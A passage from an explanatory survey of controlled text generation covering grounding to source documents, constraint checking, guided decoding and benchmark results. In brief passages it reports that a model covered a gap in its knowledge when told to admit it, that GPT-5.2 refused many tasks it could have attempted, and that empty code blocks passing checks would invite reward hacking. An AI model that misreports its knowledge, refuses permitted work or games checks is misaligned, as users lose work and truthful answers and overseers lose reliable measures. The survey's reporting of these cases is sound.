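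| Next word | With the document | Without it | Ratio | After contrast, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Three | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.82 |

"Two" is still more likely than "Three" when the model has the document, but the document makes "Three" four times as likely as it was before, so the method chooses "Three". If a document doesn't affect the probabilities of the next word, every ratio is 1 and the method changes nothing.

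This method is closer to Tu and colleagues' than it looks. For a whole answer *y*, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{p(y \mid c, x)}{p(y \mid x)} = \frac{p(c \mid y, x)}{p(c \mid x)}$$

The left side is how much the document raises the probability of the answer, and the right side is how much the answer raises the probability of the document. Since *p*(*c* | *x*) is the same for every answer, both methods would use the same signal if the model's probabilities were perfectly consistent and Tu and colleagues' score included the question. They would still weight it differently, because Tu and colleagues average their score over the document's tokens. An α of 1 therefore corresponds to a λ equal to the number of tokens, which is at least 100 for a 100-word passage.

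The left side is probably more reliable to compute, because models are trained much more on answering from a document than on guessing a document from an answer. The effect also appears in a single word rather than in tiny changes across a whole passage.

Even so, the ratio measures association, which is weaker than support. An article about an actor's death makes a summary more likely to give his age, whether or not the article mentions it. One of Shi and colleagues' examples is an article about the death of the Irish actor Lally. Ordinary decoding gave him an invented first name and an age of 82. With contrastive decoding, the summary said only that he was best known for two television series and had died in hospital on Tuesday.

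Contrast improved the summaries of all eight models tested. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, LLaMA-30B's score on FactKB, an automatic measure of factual consistency, rose from 76.8 to 87.8. The instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 with 11 billion parameters had less room to improve and rose from 90.4 to 93.1.

### Searching with a trained classifier

Choi and colleagues' method, KCTS, uses a classifier trained to judge whether a document supports a text. It combines this classifier with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play Go. Before committing to a token, the system explores a tree of possible continuations. From the text so far, it moves down the tree by repeatedly choosing the token *i* with the highest value of

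$$\frac{V_i}{n_i} + c\, p_i\, \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n_i}$$

where *V*ᵢ is the support score credited to the token, *n*ᵢ is how often the search has tried it, *N* is how often the search has tried the token before it, *p*ᵢ is its probability under the language model, and *c* is a constant. The left term favours tokens that have led to supported text, and the right term favours probable tokens that the search has rarely tried. At the end of the branch, the system adds the model's most likely next tokens, scores the new text with the classifier, and passes the score back up the tree. After a fixed number of rounds, it outputs the token it has visited most.

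The classifier has to judge unfinished text. FUDGE would train it by giving every fragment the label of the finished text, so an accurate opening would be labeled unsupported if the ending was invented. Choi and colleagues instead label each token 1 until the first unsupported token and 0 from there on. This suits evidence alignment better than politeness, because an invented claim stays unsupported whatever follows it, while a later apology can make up for a rude opening.

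Labelling tokens by hand would be slow, so the training examples were generated automatically. Some pair an answer with the wrong document. In others, a language model completes a partial answer with its randomness set high enough to make it stray. Both kinds tend to contain obvious mismatches, so the classifier may not have learned to catch slight overstatements.

KCTS was tested on conversations in which the model had to use a given Wikipedia passage. The table shows two scores out of 100 for the replies. The first measures how much their wording overlaps with the passage, and the second, from a separate evaluation model called UniEval, measures how well the passage supports them.

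| System | Shared words | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 XL alone | 34.5 | 75.7 |
| Flan-T5 XL with FUDGE | 55.3 | 83.5 |
| Flan-T5 XL with KCTS | 56.1 | 91.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 25.9 | 92.4 |
| ChatGPT | 49.4 | 96.2 |

Shared vocabulary is evidently a poor measure of support. GPT-3.5 shared the fewest words with the source but scored slightly higher for support than KCTS, while FUDGE shared about as many words as KCTS and scored much lower.

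The opening of a reply matters most. When Choi and colleagues guided only the first five tokens and let Flan-T5 XL write the rest without guidance, the support score was 85.9, almost two-thirds of the way from the unguided score to the full KCTS score. They had expected something like this because one invented claim tends to lead to more.

Three people, two of whom wrote the paper, also rated the outputs from 1 to 3. In conversation, KCTS scored 2.37 for support, against 1.95 for Flan-T5 XL alone and 2.62 for ChatGPT. In news summaries, KCTS matched ChatGPT on support, at 2.97 against 2.93, but scored only 2.40 for completeness against ChatGPT's 2.88. The method also takes a lot of computation, because each token requires many rounds of search and every round runs both the language model and the classifier. Choi and colleagues always supplied the right source text, so they did not test what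 happens when a retrieval system finds the wrong one.

### How well current models keep to their sources

FACTS Grounding gives a model a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request, and an instruction to use only the document. The table shows the percentage of answers that passed in Cheng and colleagues' results from December 2025. The last column shows the score on a different test, in which the models answered factual questions from memory.

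| Model | Grounding | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 43.2 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |

Newer models did not always do better. Gemini 3 Pro was much stronger on factual knowledge than Gemini 2.5 Pro but worse at keeping to the document. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

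These scores may understate how well the best models do, because the judges are unreliable. Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, decide whether an answer passes, and the benchmark averages their results. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human raters on 320 answers. Of the answers the raters considered fully supported, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 83% and GPT-5 passed 73%. At those rates, a model that never made an unsupported claim would score about 78%, barely above GPT-5.2's score.

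The judges also pass unsupported answers. Cheng and colleagues' figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash passed about half of those in the same sample and GPT-5 about a third. These error rates can't apply equally to every model being judged, since o3 scored lower than a model would at those rates if all its answers were unsupported. Still, with errors this common, a difference of a few points between two leading models means little.

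Two studies of AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results, reached very different figures for how many claims were supported. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that the cited sources were credible but nearly one in nine claims was unsupported. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found that, in 3,474 medical overviews, the cited text supported only 47.1% of the statements it could check. A further 4,996 factual statements had no citation. Medical claims may be harder to support fully, but the medical study also relied on an automatic classifier, HallOumi, and much of the gap could exist simply because its checker was stricter.

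Models can also cite documents while making little use of them. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 relied mainly on what they had learned in training when they answered scientific questions with a mixture of relevant and irrelevant documents in the prompt. GPT-5.5's answers were the most relevant to the questions, but its citation faithfulness was only 0.417, compared with 0.758 for a system that had extra steps to correct its search results and citations. Those steps made no statistically significant difference to citation faithfulness, so something else in the setup probably explains most of the gap. The two large models still scored higher on the official leaderboard. ChatGPT showed the same pattern on ELI5 three years earlier, when it scored higher on correctness without the passages.

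### When the document contradicts what the model learned

When a model can answer a question from memory, a correct answer does not show whether it followed the document. NQ-Swap, a dataset that Shi and colleagues used, addresses this by replacing the correct answer in each document with the name of a random person, place or other thing. A model that follows the document should give the replacement. The table shows the percentage of questions for which models gave the expected answer, with the altered and original documents.

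| Model | Altered, ordinary decoding | Altered, with contrast | Original, ordinary decoding | Original, with contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-30B | 14.7 | 29.0 | 29.4 | 35.5 |
| LLaMA-30B | 9.6 | 37.7 | 23.8 | 34.0 |
| FLAN-T5, 11B | 73.0 | 77.1 | 85.5 | 82.5 |

Contrast nearly quadrupled LLaMA-30B's score on the altered documents, but FLAN-T5 did about twice as well without it. FLAN-T5's training included the original questions, which taught it to take answers from a document. Contrast made FLAN-T5 slightly worse on the original documents, which agreed with its memory. Among OPT models, the gain from contrast grew with size, which suggests that larger models of that generation relied more on memory.

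An instruction can also conflict with what a model learned in training. MemoTrap, another dataset in the study, contains instructions to write a familiar saying with an unfamiliar ending, such as a quotation that starts with "Better late than" and ends in "early". For this dataset, the contrast used the instruction in place of the document. LLaMA-30B produced the required ending in 25.8% of cases without contrast and 50.6% with it, and FLAN-T5 did so in 82.0% and 88.7%.

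*Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) proposes another form of contrast. It cites AdaCAD, which adapts decoding to the conflict between document and memory, and a "no-worse" version meant to avoid harm where contrast isn't needed. The results from *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* suggest that recent large models can still favor memory over the documents they are given. But those documents were noisy and were not designed to contradict the models' memory, and ignoring a bad search result is often sensible.

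Whether a model should follow a document that contradicts its training data depends on why the two disagree. In the World Cup example, the document is newer than the training data, so following it gives the right answer. In NQ-Swap, the document is wrong by design. Someone who asked about the Eiffel Tower would probably want to know that the brochure gives 1899 but the real date is 1889. Under FACTS Grounding's rules, that answer should fail because the brochure doesn't support the correction.

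## Which constraints a description covers and which it misses

Tu and colleagues present their method as suitable for any constraint that someone can put into natural language. This is true in the weak sense that a satisfaction score can be computed for any sentence, even "The number of words in this text is prime." But the score helps only if the sentence is clear, the model can write text that complies, and some checker can tell compliant text from the rest. For guided decoding, the checker should also work on unfinished text. Many constraints meet only some of these conditions.

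| Constraint | Can a sentence state it clearly? | Can a model act on it? | Can a checker judge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic or style | Well enough | Usually | Mostly, but style may change before the end |
| Exact count | Yes | Less reliably alongside other constraints | Exactly, once the text is finished |
| Banned letter | Yes | Often not | Exactly, at every token |
| Order or position | Yes | Sometimes | Often as soon as the text breaks the rule |
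| Vague standard, such as "tasteful" | No | By its own idea of the standard | Judges disagree |
| Constraint that needs missing knowledge | Yes | Only with the knowledge supplied | Only with the same knowledge |
| Conflicting constraints | Each one separately | No | Yes, and every text fails |
| Share of a set of texts | Yes | Not within one text | Only over many texts |

### Topic and style

Descriptions work best for topic and style, because people roughly agree on what a cheerful text about travel is and models have seen plenty of examples. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Controllable Generation under Diversified Instructions*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced CoDI-Eval, a test with many wordings of such requests. They wrote 20 instructions for each kind of constraint, then had GPT-3.5 add more and reword them until most kinds had 1,000. The table gives success rates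 as percentages.

| Constraint | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 91.6 | 88.0 |
| Topic | 93.5 | 95.1 |
| Sentiment and topic together | 70.2 | 76.1 |
| Keywords | 86.2 | 80.1 |
| Length | 73.8 | 55.0 |
| No toxicity in 20 continuations | 93.6 | 88.7 |

GPT-4's average was 84.8%, so prompting alone already worked fairly well at the start of 2024. Its 70% for sentiment and topic together is surprisingly low, since independent failures would have given 86% (0.916 × 0.935). Some combinations were probably awkward, because the test paired nine sentiments with 18 topics. The checkers were also less accurate on this task, matching human judgments 89.5% of the time, compared with 94.5% for sentiment alone and 98.5% for topic alone.

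The topic of a text is often clear after a sentence, but its tone can change at any point, so guiding tone may require lookahead. *Constrained Decoding with Speculative Lookaheads* reports that full lookahead takes 8.62 to 15.35 times as much computation as greedy decoding.

### Exact counts and banned letters

The instruction "exactly 50 words" is clear, and a program can check it without error, but a model may still be unable to follow it. On CoDI-Eval, GPT-3.5 met a minimum word count 98% of the time and a maximum 76% of the time. It stayed within a given range 58% of the time, came close to a given number 37% of the time, and matched an exact number only 6% of the time.

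Chen and colleagues examined whether models misunderstand requests for a specific length or cannot carry them out. They trained LLaMA-7B on requests for texts of 10 or 200 words, and its results improved by 20% for 10 words but only 1% for 200. The two requests are equally easy to understand, so the difference suggests the model could not keep count over a longer text. It produces tokens, which do not correspond exactly to words, and has no explicit mechanism for counting.

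Later models are far better at some kinds of counting, at least when the prompt contains no other constraints. In 2026, Vasileva published results for 15 models on 36 kinds of constraint, all of which programs can check. The table shows how often the models satisfied some of these constraints, first when each was the only constraint and then averaged over prompts with one to twelve constraints.

| Constraint | Alone | Average over all prompts |
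|---|---|---|
| Include a given word | 98% | 80% |
| Leave out a given word | 98% | 90% |
| Write an exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Write an exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |
| Make the sentences' first letters spell a word | 99% | 50% |
| Leave out a given letter | 47% | 51% |
| State the text's own word count correctly | 22% | 13% |

As Vasileva added constraints, compliance generally fell most for those that require attention until the end of the text, such as keeping to a number of paragraphs, and less for those that take a single decision, such as leaving out a word.

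Letter bans had a low success rate from the start, so they aren't a real exception even though that rate hardly changed. Models read and write whole tokens, so they have little direct access to the letters inside them. In the failures where a model had tried to comply, 70.6% of the violations came in the first fifth of the answer. This suggests that many of these answers barely followed the ban, since a fairly common letter soon turns up in ordinary English. Some models broke the rule while explaining it, by writing that the text had "no letter 'k'". GPT-5.2 mostly declined to try, with refusals making up 443 of its 493 failures.

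A program can easily enforce a letter ban without a description by excluding every token that contains the letter, starting from the first word. Tu and colleagues' score would have to detect the letter's absence from the model's probabilities, which is much harder.

However, deleting tokens can leave a model with no allowed next token. Iturbide, Yovine and Carrasco (2026), in *A Formal Approach for Understanding the Behavior of Constrained Language Models*, made GPT-2 write a decimal number using only digits and a point, chosen from its 200 most likely tokens. In about 43% of attempts, it reached a dead end, a prefix after which none of those 200 tokens was allowed and it could not stop either. Their system then goes back one token, bans the token that led to the dead end, and continues from there. It keeps the ban, so dead ends become rarer the more it generates.

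### Order and position

A description can easily specify the order of keywords, but models follow that order less reliably than they include the keywords. Vasileva cites a 2025 test called Ordered CommonGen, in which the best of 36 models put the keywords in the requested order only 75% of the time.

*COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives harder examples. One constraint requires a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order. Twelve models failed all 369 of their combined attempts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 4 of 31. Another constraint requires each sentence to begin with the last word of the previous one. Claude Opus 4.6 ended one sentence of a poem with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light", so the program rejected the poem, though a human reader might have accepted it.

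The satisfaction score is poorly suited to constraints on grammatical roles because it depends so much on shared words. If a description asks for the dog as subject and the ball as object, "The dog chased the ball" and "The ball chased the dog" share the same words with it, but only the first satisfies it. *NeuroStructural Decoding* (2023) handles this case by parsing each unfinished sentence during decoding. This requires a parser adapted to incomplete sentences, so someone has to build a tool for grammatical roles before the system can enforce them.

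### Vague standards and missing knowledge

The instruction "Keep it tasteful" doesn't define what counts as tasteful. A model can avoid crude jokes and garish imagery, but whether it has complied depends on whose taste counts. If it writes a gentle joke for a funeral notice, one editor may keep the joke while another cuts it, and more computation won't settle their disagreement.

Judges disagree even about more concrete criteria. In one part of COMPLEXIF, language models judge whether answers meet criteria such as keeping a playful but professional tone. Pairs of judges gave the same verdict on about 93–95% of items, but around 90% of items passed, so they would have agreed on about 85% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was between 0.53 and 0.64, where 1 means perfect agreement. Changing the judge shifted a model's score by 7.1 points on average but barely changed the ranking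 of models.

Replacing "tasteful" with "no jokes about death and no more than one exclamation mark" makes the constraint easier to judge. Judges will then agree more often, but about something narrower, since a tasteless text can easily satisfy both rules.

Other constraints are clear but depend on facts the model lacks. Without the catalogue, a model cannot follow the instruction "mention only products in our current catalogue", and a judge cannot check the result. COGNACGEN, for instance, did much better once it had the database's lists of names. Supplying the facts largely reduces the problem to making the text agree with a document.

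A model may hide a gap in its knowledge even when the prompt tells it to admit one. One COMPLEXIF task told the model to play a social media strategist whose knowledge ended in early 2023 and to admit its limits if asked about later trends. When the user asked what was popular in June 2024, Gemini 3.1 Pro offered "the absolute latest playbook". It kept the right tone, suggested hashtags and included an emoji, so it met every criterion except the one about its knowledge limits.

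### Constraints that conflict

No text can avoid the letter "e" and include the word "telephone". A program can check each requirement, but it will always report that at least one failed. Vasileva gave models 444 such impossible tasks to see which constraint they would keep. When a required word conflicted with a banned letter, they kept the word 73% of the time and never kept the letter ban. When a ban on digits conflicted with a request for numbers that added up to a given total, they kept the ban 91% of the time and never met the request. All 15 models had these priorities, which matters if the user would have chosen differently.

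Many conflicts are less obvious. For example, a text can't have exactly 50 words and also contain six sentences of at least ten words each, because those sentences would need at least 60 words. When Vasileva drew constraints at random, her program rejected about 32% of the combinations of four and 98% of the combinations of twelve as impossible to satisfy. People choose constraints more carefully than that, but if they keep adding rules to a prompt, some are still likely to conflict.

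When constraints conflict, guided decoding can still give an answer because it adds up weighted scores, and the output tends to satisfy the constraint with more weight. This is useful if the user chose the weights for such a conflict. A system that accepts only full compliance will keep trying forever. Pointing out the contradiction may be the most helpful response, but models also refuse tasks that are possible. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 refused about half of the possible tasks that they failed, while Llama and Grok models refused fewer than 1%.

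### Constraints on a set of outputs

Suppose the editor of an online encyclopedia wants half of its new biographies to be of women. The request is clear, but no single biography can meet or violate it, so scoring one text against the sentence "half of the biographies should be of women" doesn't measure what the editor wants.

In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) treat a requirement that half of the generated biographies be about women as a condition on everything the model might write. They define a feature φ that is 1 if a biography is about a woman and 0 otherwise, then require φ to average 0.5 over all outputs. The same notation covers ordinary constraints, which every text must meet, by setting the average to 1.

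Many distributions would satisfy these conditions. Khalifa and colleagues choose the one closest to the original model *a*, using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The solution, or an arbitrarily close approximation to it, has the form

$$p(x) \propto a(x)\, e^{\sum_i \lambda_i \phi_i(x)}$$

where *x* is a complete text and each λᵢ is the weight of one feature. The required averages determine these weights, so nobody has to tune them by trial and error.

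In one experiment, a version of GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia biographies wrote about women only 7.4% of the time. To raise that share to half, the formula has to multiply the probability of every biography of a woman by 0.926/0.074, or about 12.5, relative to the others, which gives a λ of about 2.5. Relative probabilities within each group stay the same, so the change should not otherwise affect what the model writes about either group.

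If every condition applies to individual texts, the formula reduces to the original model with the non-compliant texts removed. Kim and colleagues use the same ideal. In tests on a lexical constraint and on reversing a text's sentiment, their method, GUARD, made every output comply and stayed close to that ideal.

The formula also looks a lot like Tu and colleagues' objective, since its logarithm is the model's log-probability plus a weighted score. A score for individual texts can therefore produce the right share of texts about women if the weight is right and the system *samples* from the resulting distribution. Tu and colleagues instead search for the single best text, so given the same prompt each time, their system would either always write about a woman or never do so, whatever the weight.

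Sampling from the formula is difficult because it scores only complete texts, while a language model has to choose one token at a time. Khalifa and colleagues trained a new model to imitate the ideal distribution, and it wrote about women roughly 36% of the time, up from 7.4% but still well below half. When they also required every biography to be about a scientist, the share about science rose from 1.2% to 74.7%, but the share about women reached only 28.8%.

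Their experiments also show why a set of texts can be useless even if each text meets the constraint. In one experiment, which aimed for very positive text, a comparison method rewarded the model for finding the most probable text that met the constraint. All 10,000 of its samples were the same sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism, and a classifier gave every copy the maximum score.

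Iturbide and colleagues found a subtler case by computing the probabilities of a model's possible answers instead of looking at a few samples. They asked Qwen3-4B for a number between −1 and 1. With the default settings, negative numbers had zero probability among the short answers they examined. An answer such as 0.5 meets the request, so checking answers one at a time won't reveal that negative numbers are missing.

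Checking whether a model produces the right share of each kind of text takes many texts. A balanced model would produce between 40 and 60 biographies of women in a batch of 100 about 96% of the time, so a batch with 42 is no evidence of bias. For a simple quota, the editor can avoid the problem by having a program choose at random, with equal odds, whether each request asks for a biography of a woman or a man. This turns a constraint on the set into one on each text. The same approach is much harder for "make the stories varied", because someone would have to list the kinds of variety in advance.

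### How failures accumulate

If a model meets each constraint 90% of the time and its failures are independent, it will meet ten constraints at once only about 35% of the time, since 0.9 to the tenth power is about 0.35. To meet all ten 90% of the time, it would have to meet each one about 99% of the time.

Vasileva's results show a steep decline of this kind. With one constraint, the average success rate over the 15 models was 70.7%. With eight, they still met 40.7% of the individual constraints, but they met all eight in only 5.7% of the texts. Individual constraints also became harder to meet as others joined them. With *k* constraints, the average rate was close to

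$$72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

so each added constraint cost about 8% of the remaining rate.

If each constraint independently had a 40.7% chance of being met, all eight would be met in only 0.08% of texts, about one-seventieth of the observed figure. Part of the discrepancy comes from averaging over very different models. GPT-5.5 met 80.2% of individual constraints when the prompt contained eight, so if the constraints were independent, it would meet all eight in 17% of texts. Doing this calculation for each model and then averaging gives about 1.5%, which is still below the observed figure.

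Failures must tend to occur together, because a refusal or an answer cut off by the output limit can fail all eight constraints at once. When Vasileva allowed Claude Opus 4.7 longer outputs, it moved from tenth place to second. A wrong number of sentences also breaks every rule that depends on that number.

She calls the failures nearly independent because the average correlation between pairs of constraints was only 0.067, but even correlations that small add up over eight constraints. Her direct comparison with independence is also inconclusive. Models beat the prediction by 26 points even with a single constraint, where there is no other failure to depend on. The prediction probably used success rates averaged over all prompts, including those with the most constraints.

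COMPLEXIF tests fewer constraints but in more realistic conditions. Xu and colleagues took requests from existing datasets, expanded them into conversations of 4 to 10 user turns, and added one to three checkable constraints at different points. The model must satisfy all of them in its last reply. They kept a task only if a strong model had succeeded in at least one of eight attempts. Even so, the best of the 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4% of these tasks, and the average was 25.1%.

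| Constraints | Tasks passed, average of 14 models | Expected if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| 2 | 20.5% | About 17.5% |
| 3 | 12.5% | About 6.5% |

Every model did better than independence predicts, and with three constraints the average success rate was nearly twice the predicted rate. Xu and colleagues attribute this to differences in difficulty between tasks, since a model that misses one constraint in a hard task is likely to miss the others too. In 36% of the tasks they analysed, all the models failed. Although its predictions are too low, independence is still a fair explanation of why success falls so quickly.

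Unlike in Vasileva's study, adding constraints did not make individual ones harder to meet, possibly because the filter had removed the combinations that a strong model could not manage. Models met constraints from the first turn as often as those from just before the reply, so forgetting does not explain the failures, although this may not hold for conversations much longer than ten turns.

Requirements such as tone and audience also become harder to meet together as their number grows. Models met 90.6% of these requirements individually, but the share of tasks they passed fell from 75.7% with one to three criteria to 28.3% with 15 to 20. The last figure is rough because only 24 tasks had that many criteria.

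In Vasileva's tests, giving models five tries at each task let them handle one or two more constraints. This was about two-fifths of the gain that independent attempts would give, because a model that fails a particular task tends to fail it again in the same way. Telling models to write a plan first made no consistent difference. In COMPLEXIF, longer reasoning raised Qwen3.5 27B's score from 22.3% to 37.6% but used about eight times as many tokens.

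### Translating part of the description into a program

A description often mixes requirements that a program can check with others that it cannot. In "Write a cheerful text about education in exactly 120 words", a program can check the word count but not the tone or topic. A language model that judges the whole request at once may approve a cheerful text about education that is 131 words long.

In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) check constraints with a language model, code and a logic solver. The language model first lists the constraints and writes a logical formula for how they combine, since a user may want one thing *or* another. It then sorts them into those that code can check and those that require judgement. The model writes a short Python program to check the word count, and separate questions about the tone and the topic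 for a model to answer. The logic solver then combines the verdicts according to the formula.

The test used 820 texts with known verdicts, of which 391 followed their instructions and 429 did not. All the checkers in the table used GPT-4.1.

| Checker | F1 score | Bad texts approved | Good texts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question about the whole text | 69.1% | 347 | 2 |
| Separate questions, combined by the solver | 84.0% | 81 | 49 |
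| Programs where possible, questions for the rest | 94.8% | 23 | 18 |

When asked the single question, the model judge approved four-fifths of the bad texts. Splitting up the instruction prevented many of these errors, and the programs prevented most of the rest, largely because GPT-4.1 estimates the number of words instead of counting them. The test probably makes the model judge look slightly better than it is, because tone and topic were the only requirements that needed judgement. Su and colleagues chose them because people disagree more about qualities such as clarity.

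The detailed verdicts also help a model correct itself. Su and colleagues had GPT-4.1 retry nine instructions it had failed to follow. When they told it which constraint it had broken and how, it met all nine within five rounds. When they told it only that the text had failed, it still had not met three of them after 15 rounds.

The method depends on a correct translation, and smaller models translate badly. GPT-4o-mini put at least one constraint in the wrong category in 508 of the 820 cases. If a text must be about education, it might write a program that looks for the word "education". That program would reject an essay about teachers, pupils and exams that doesn't use the word, and approve a recipe that mentions it once. The method's F1 score with GPT-4o-mini was 37.3%, compared with 66.6% for a single question, which is less exact but judges the right requirement.

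A program that checks a requirement can seem right and still miss the requirement's purpose. One of Vasileva's constraints asked for code blocks, and in 82.4% of the answers that passed, the blocks were empty. Nobody had thought to rule out empty blocks, though no user wants them. Using such a program as a reward in training would invite reward hacking.

A wrong program that runs without errors is a bigger problem than one that crashes, because the mistake goes unnoticed. When a program crashes, Su and colleagues' system tries to repair it up to three times, then has a model judge that constraint instead. A correct program can also receive the wrong input. The full system approved 23 bad texts, all because GPT-4.1 retyped the text when passing it to the checker and changed it into a version that complied. Using code to copy the text would prevent this.

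Translation also loses the difference between what a user requires and what they would merely like, because the formula treats every constraint as essential. A contradictory request can therefore make the system retry endlessly. Su and colleagues suggest looking for the best compromise in such cases, but that requires information about how much each constraint matters, which people seldom include in the description.

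## Instructing the model compared with guiding its decoding

The argument for guided decoding assumes that models sometimes ignore instructions, that a separate score detects some of these failures, and that the improvement is worth the extra computation. The first assumption is clearly true, especially when there are many constraints. The second depends on how the score is produced. A program that counts keywords detects every missing one, but when a language model supplies the score, as in Tu and colleagues' method, it may overlook a veiled insult for the same reason that the writing model produced it. Testing the third requires comparing guided decoding with other uses of the same computation, which few papers do.

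One advantage of instruction is that a model told to "end with a question" before it starts can plan the whole answer around that ending. Instruction also doesn't push the model towards improbable words, so the text should stay fluent. Finally, it works with any model that returns text, whereas guided decoding needs token probabilities, which companies selling access to a model may not provide.

### ConGenBench

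Ashok and Póczos compared the two approaches on part of ConGenBench, their collection of 17 task datasets. For most stylistic constraints, they used 50 prompts and generated one text per prompt with each method. The topic test had only 20 prompts. Three paid raters scored each text from 1 to 10 for fluency and for meeting the constraint. The researchers used plain instructions, such as "Make the output nontoxic", and did not try to improve them. The guided methods, FUDGE and NeuroLogic A\*esque, used classifiers trained on texts that GPT-3.5 had labelled. "Reranking" means producing several texts with a wide beam search and returning the one the classifier scores highest. The table gives the constraint scores for Mistral Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model.

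| Method | Not toxic | Positive | World news | Sensational | Exciting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 7.86 | 8.11 | 7.89 | 7.20 | 7.53 |
| Instruction with two examples | 7.72 | 7.69 | 7.72 | 7.04 | 7.55 |
| NeuroLogic A\*esque | 7.48 | 7.53 | 7.21 | 6.93 | 7.03 |
| FUDGE | 7.35 | 7.49 | 7.14 | 7.18 | 6.97 |
| Reranking | 6.56 | 7.67 | 7.16 | 6.75 | 6.75 |
| One of the authors, writing by hand | 7.92 | 8.04 | 7.84 | 7.24 | 7.44 |

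The toxicity scores come with a stated margin of 0.43. The plain instruction leads NeuroLogic by 0.38 and FUDGE by 0.51, so it is tempting to dismiss the first lead as noise and accept the second. But the 0.43 is a standard deviation averaged over all models and methods, and Ashok and Póczos don't say what varied. If it describes the spread of scores across the 50 texts, the standard error of the difference between two methods is about

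$$\sqrt{2} \times \frac{0.43}{\sqrt{50}} \approx 0.09$$

and both leads are far too large to be chance. If it describes the uncertainty in each method's average, the standard error is about 0.6 and neither lead means much.

The consistency of the results is better evidence. The plain instruction beat both guided methods on all five constraints, though it beat FUDGE by only 0.02 on sensationalism. It also produced more fluent text, by a small margin on toxicity (7.66 against 7.48 and 7.61) and a larger one on world news (7.72 against 7.34 and 7.27). Instructions also did better on toxicity and sentiment with two other model families, but there the guided methods used base models and the instructions used instruction-tuned ones, so the comparison mixes the effect of the method with the effect of instruction tuning.

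Ashok and Póczos report no run that combined an instruction with guided decoding. Their results favour replacing guidance with instruction, but don't show whether using both would work better than instruction alone. In Tu and colleagues' keyword tests, adding guidance to the instruction did improve the results.

Prompting did much worse on structural constraints, where programs checked the output. Ashok and Póczos say people can easily get near-perfect results on these tasks. The table shows success rates for Mistral Instruct on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

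| Required length | Reranking | Instruction | NeuroLogic A\*esque |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 words | 2% | 72% | 5% |
| Exactly 5 words | 2% | 12% | 3% |
| Exactly 10 words | 0% | 14% | 9% |
| Exactly 1 sentence | 6% | 88% | 50% |
| Exactly 2 sentences | 62% | 92% | 100% |
| Exactly 3 sentences | 78% | 88% | 96% |

Guiding the decoding worked better than instructing the model only when the target length was two or three sentences. The model probably writes about that much anyway, since reranking also did fairly well at those lengths. If a model tends to write thirty words, a decoding method has few chances to stop it after five, but an instruction changes that tendency.

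The tests also required exactly one noun, exactly two verbs or no pronouns. Every method scored 0% on the first two and almost always 100% on the third. A counting program that nearly always returned zero would produce the same pattern, so the counter may have been faulty.

### What guidance costs

Tu and colleagues' method took about five times as long as greedy decoding on CommonGen and six times as long on ELI5. The slowdown grows roughly in proportion to *k*, the number of partial texts the search keeps, so they suggest using a smaller *k* or a smaller scoring model. Other methods can be far slower. When Ashok and Póczos tried to generate ironic stories using old graphics cards, FUDGE took 14 hours to write five, and NeuroLogic had not finished one after 24 hours.

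Much of the extra time comes from scoring candidate tokens separately. In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) timed several methods that guide a model with a reward, which is a score learned from human preferences. Writing 100 summaries took 2 minutes without guidance and about 30 minutes with each of three methods that call the reward model for every candidate, about 600 times per summary. Their own method scores every possible next token in one call. It took 5 minutes and raised the average reward from 0.98 to 2.05.

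Two models trained on the same kind of preferences reached 2.05 and 2.08 in the original 2 minutes. Training is therefore the better choice for a requirement that stays the same over millions of texts. Guidance makes more sense when the requirement changes often, but the fast method of Rashid and colleagues also needs a trained scorer, so changing the requirement takes more than writing a new description.

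If a program can check the constraint token by token, forbidden tokens can be deleted during decoding, but this normally means testing the whole vocabulary, often more than 100,000 tokens, at every step. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster method that draws a token first and tests only that one. If the token fails, the method removes it and draws again. It typically tests two or three tokens per step. On a task that required text to match a pattern, it took 0.13 seconds per text, compared with 6.91 for testing the whole vocabulary, and was just as accurate.

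The shortcut has a drawback. Sequential Monte Carlo weights each draft by *Z*, the share of the next-token probability that passes the test, and a system that tests only a few tokens doesn't know *Z*. Lipkin and colleagues estimate it by drawing until a second token passes:

$$\hat{Z} = \frac{1 - \psi}{n + 1}$$

Here ψ is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first pass, and *n* is the total number rejected. Suppose the only forbidden token is "bad", with probability 0.9, so *Z* is 0.1. If the first draw is "bad", the estimate is (1 − 0.9)/2, or 0.05. If the first draw passes, the estimate is 0.5 when the next draw is "bad" and 1 when it isn't. The average estimate is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.09 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1, which is exactly 0.1. Single estimates are rough, but sequential Monte Carlo only requires them to be right on average.

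### Spending the time on more drafts

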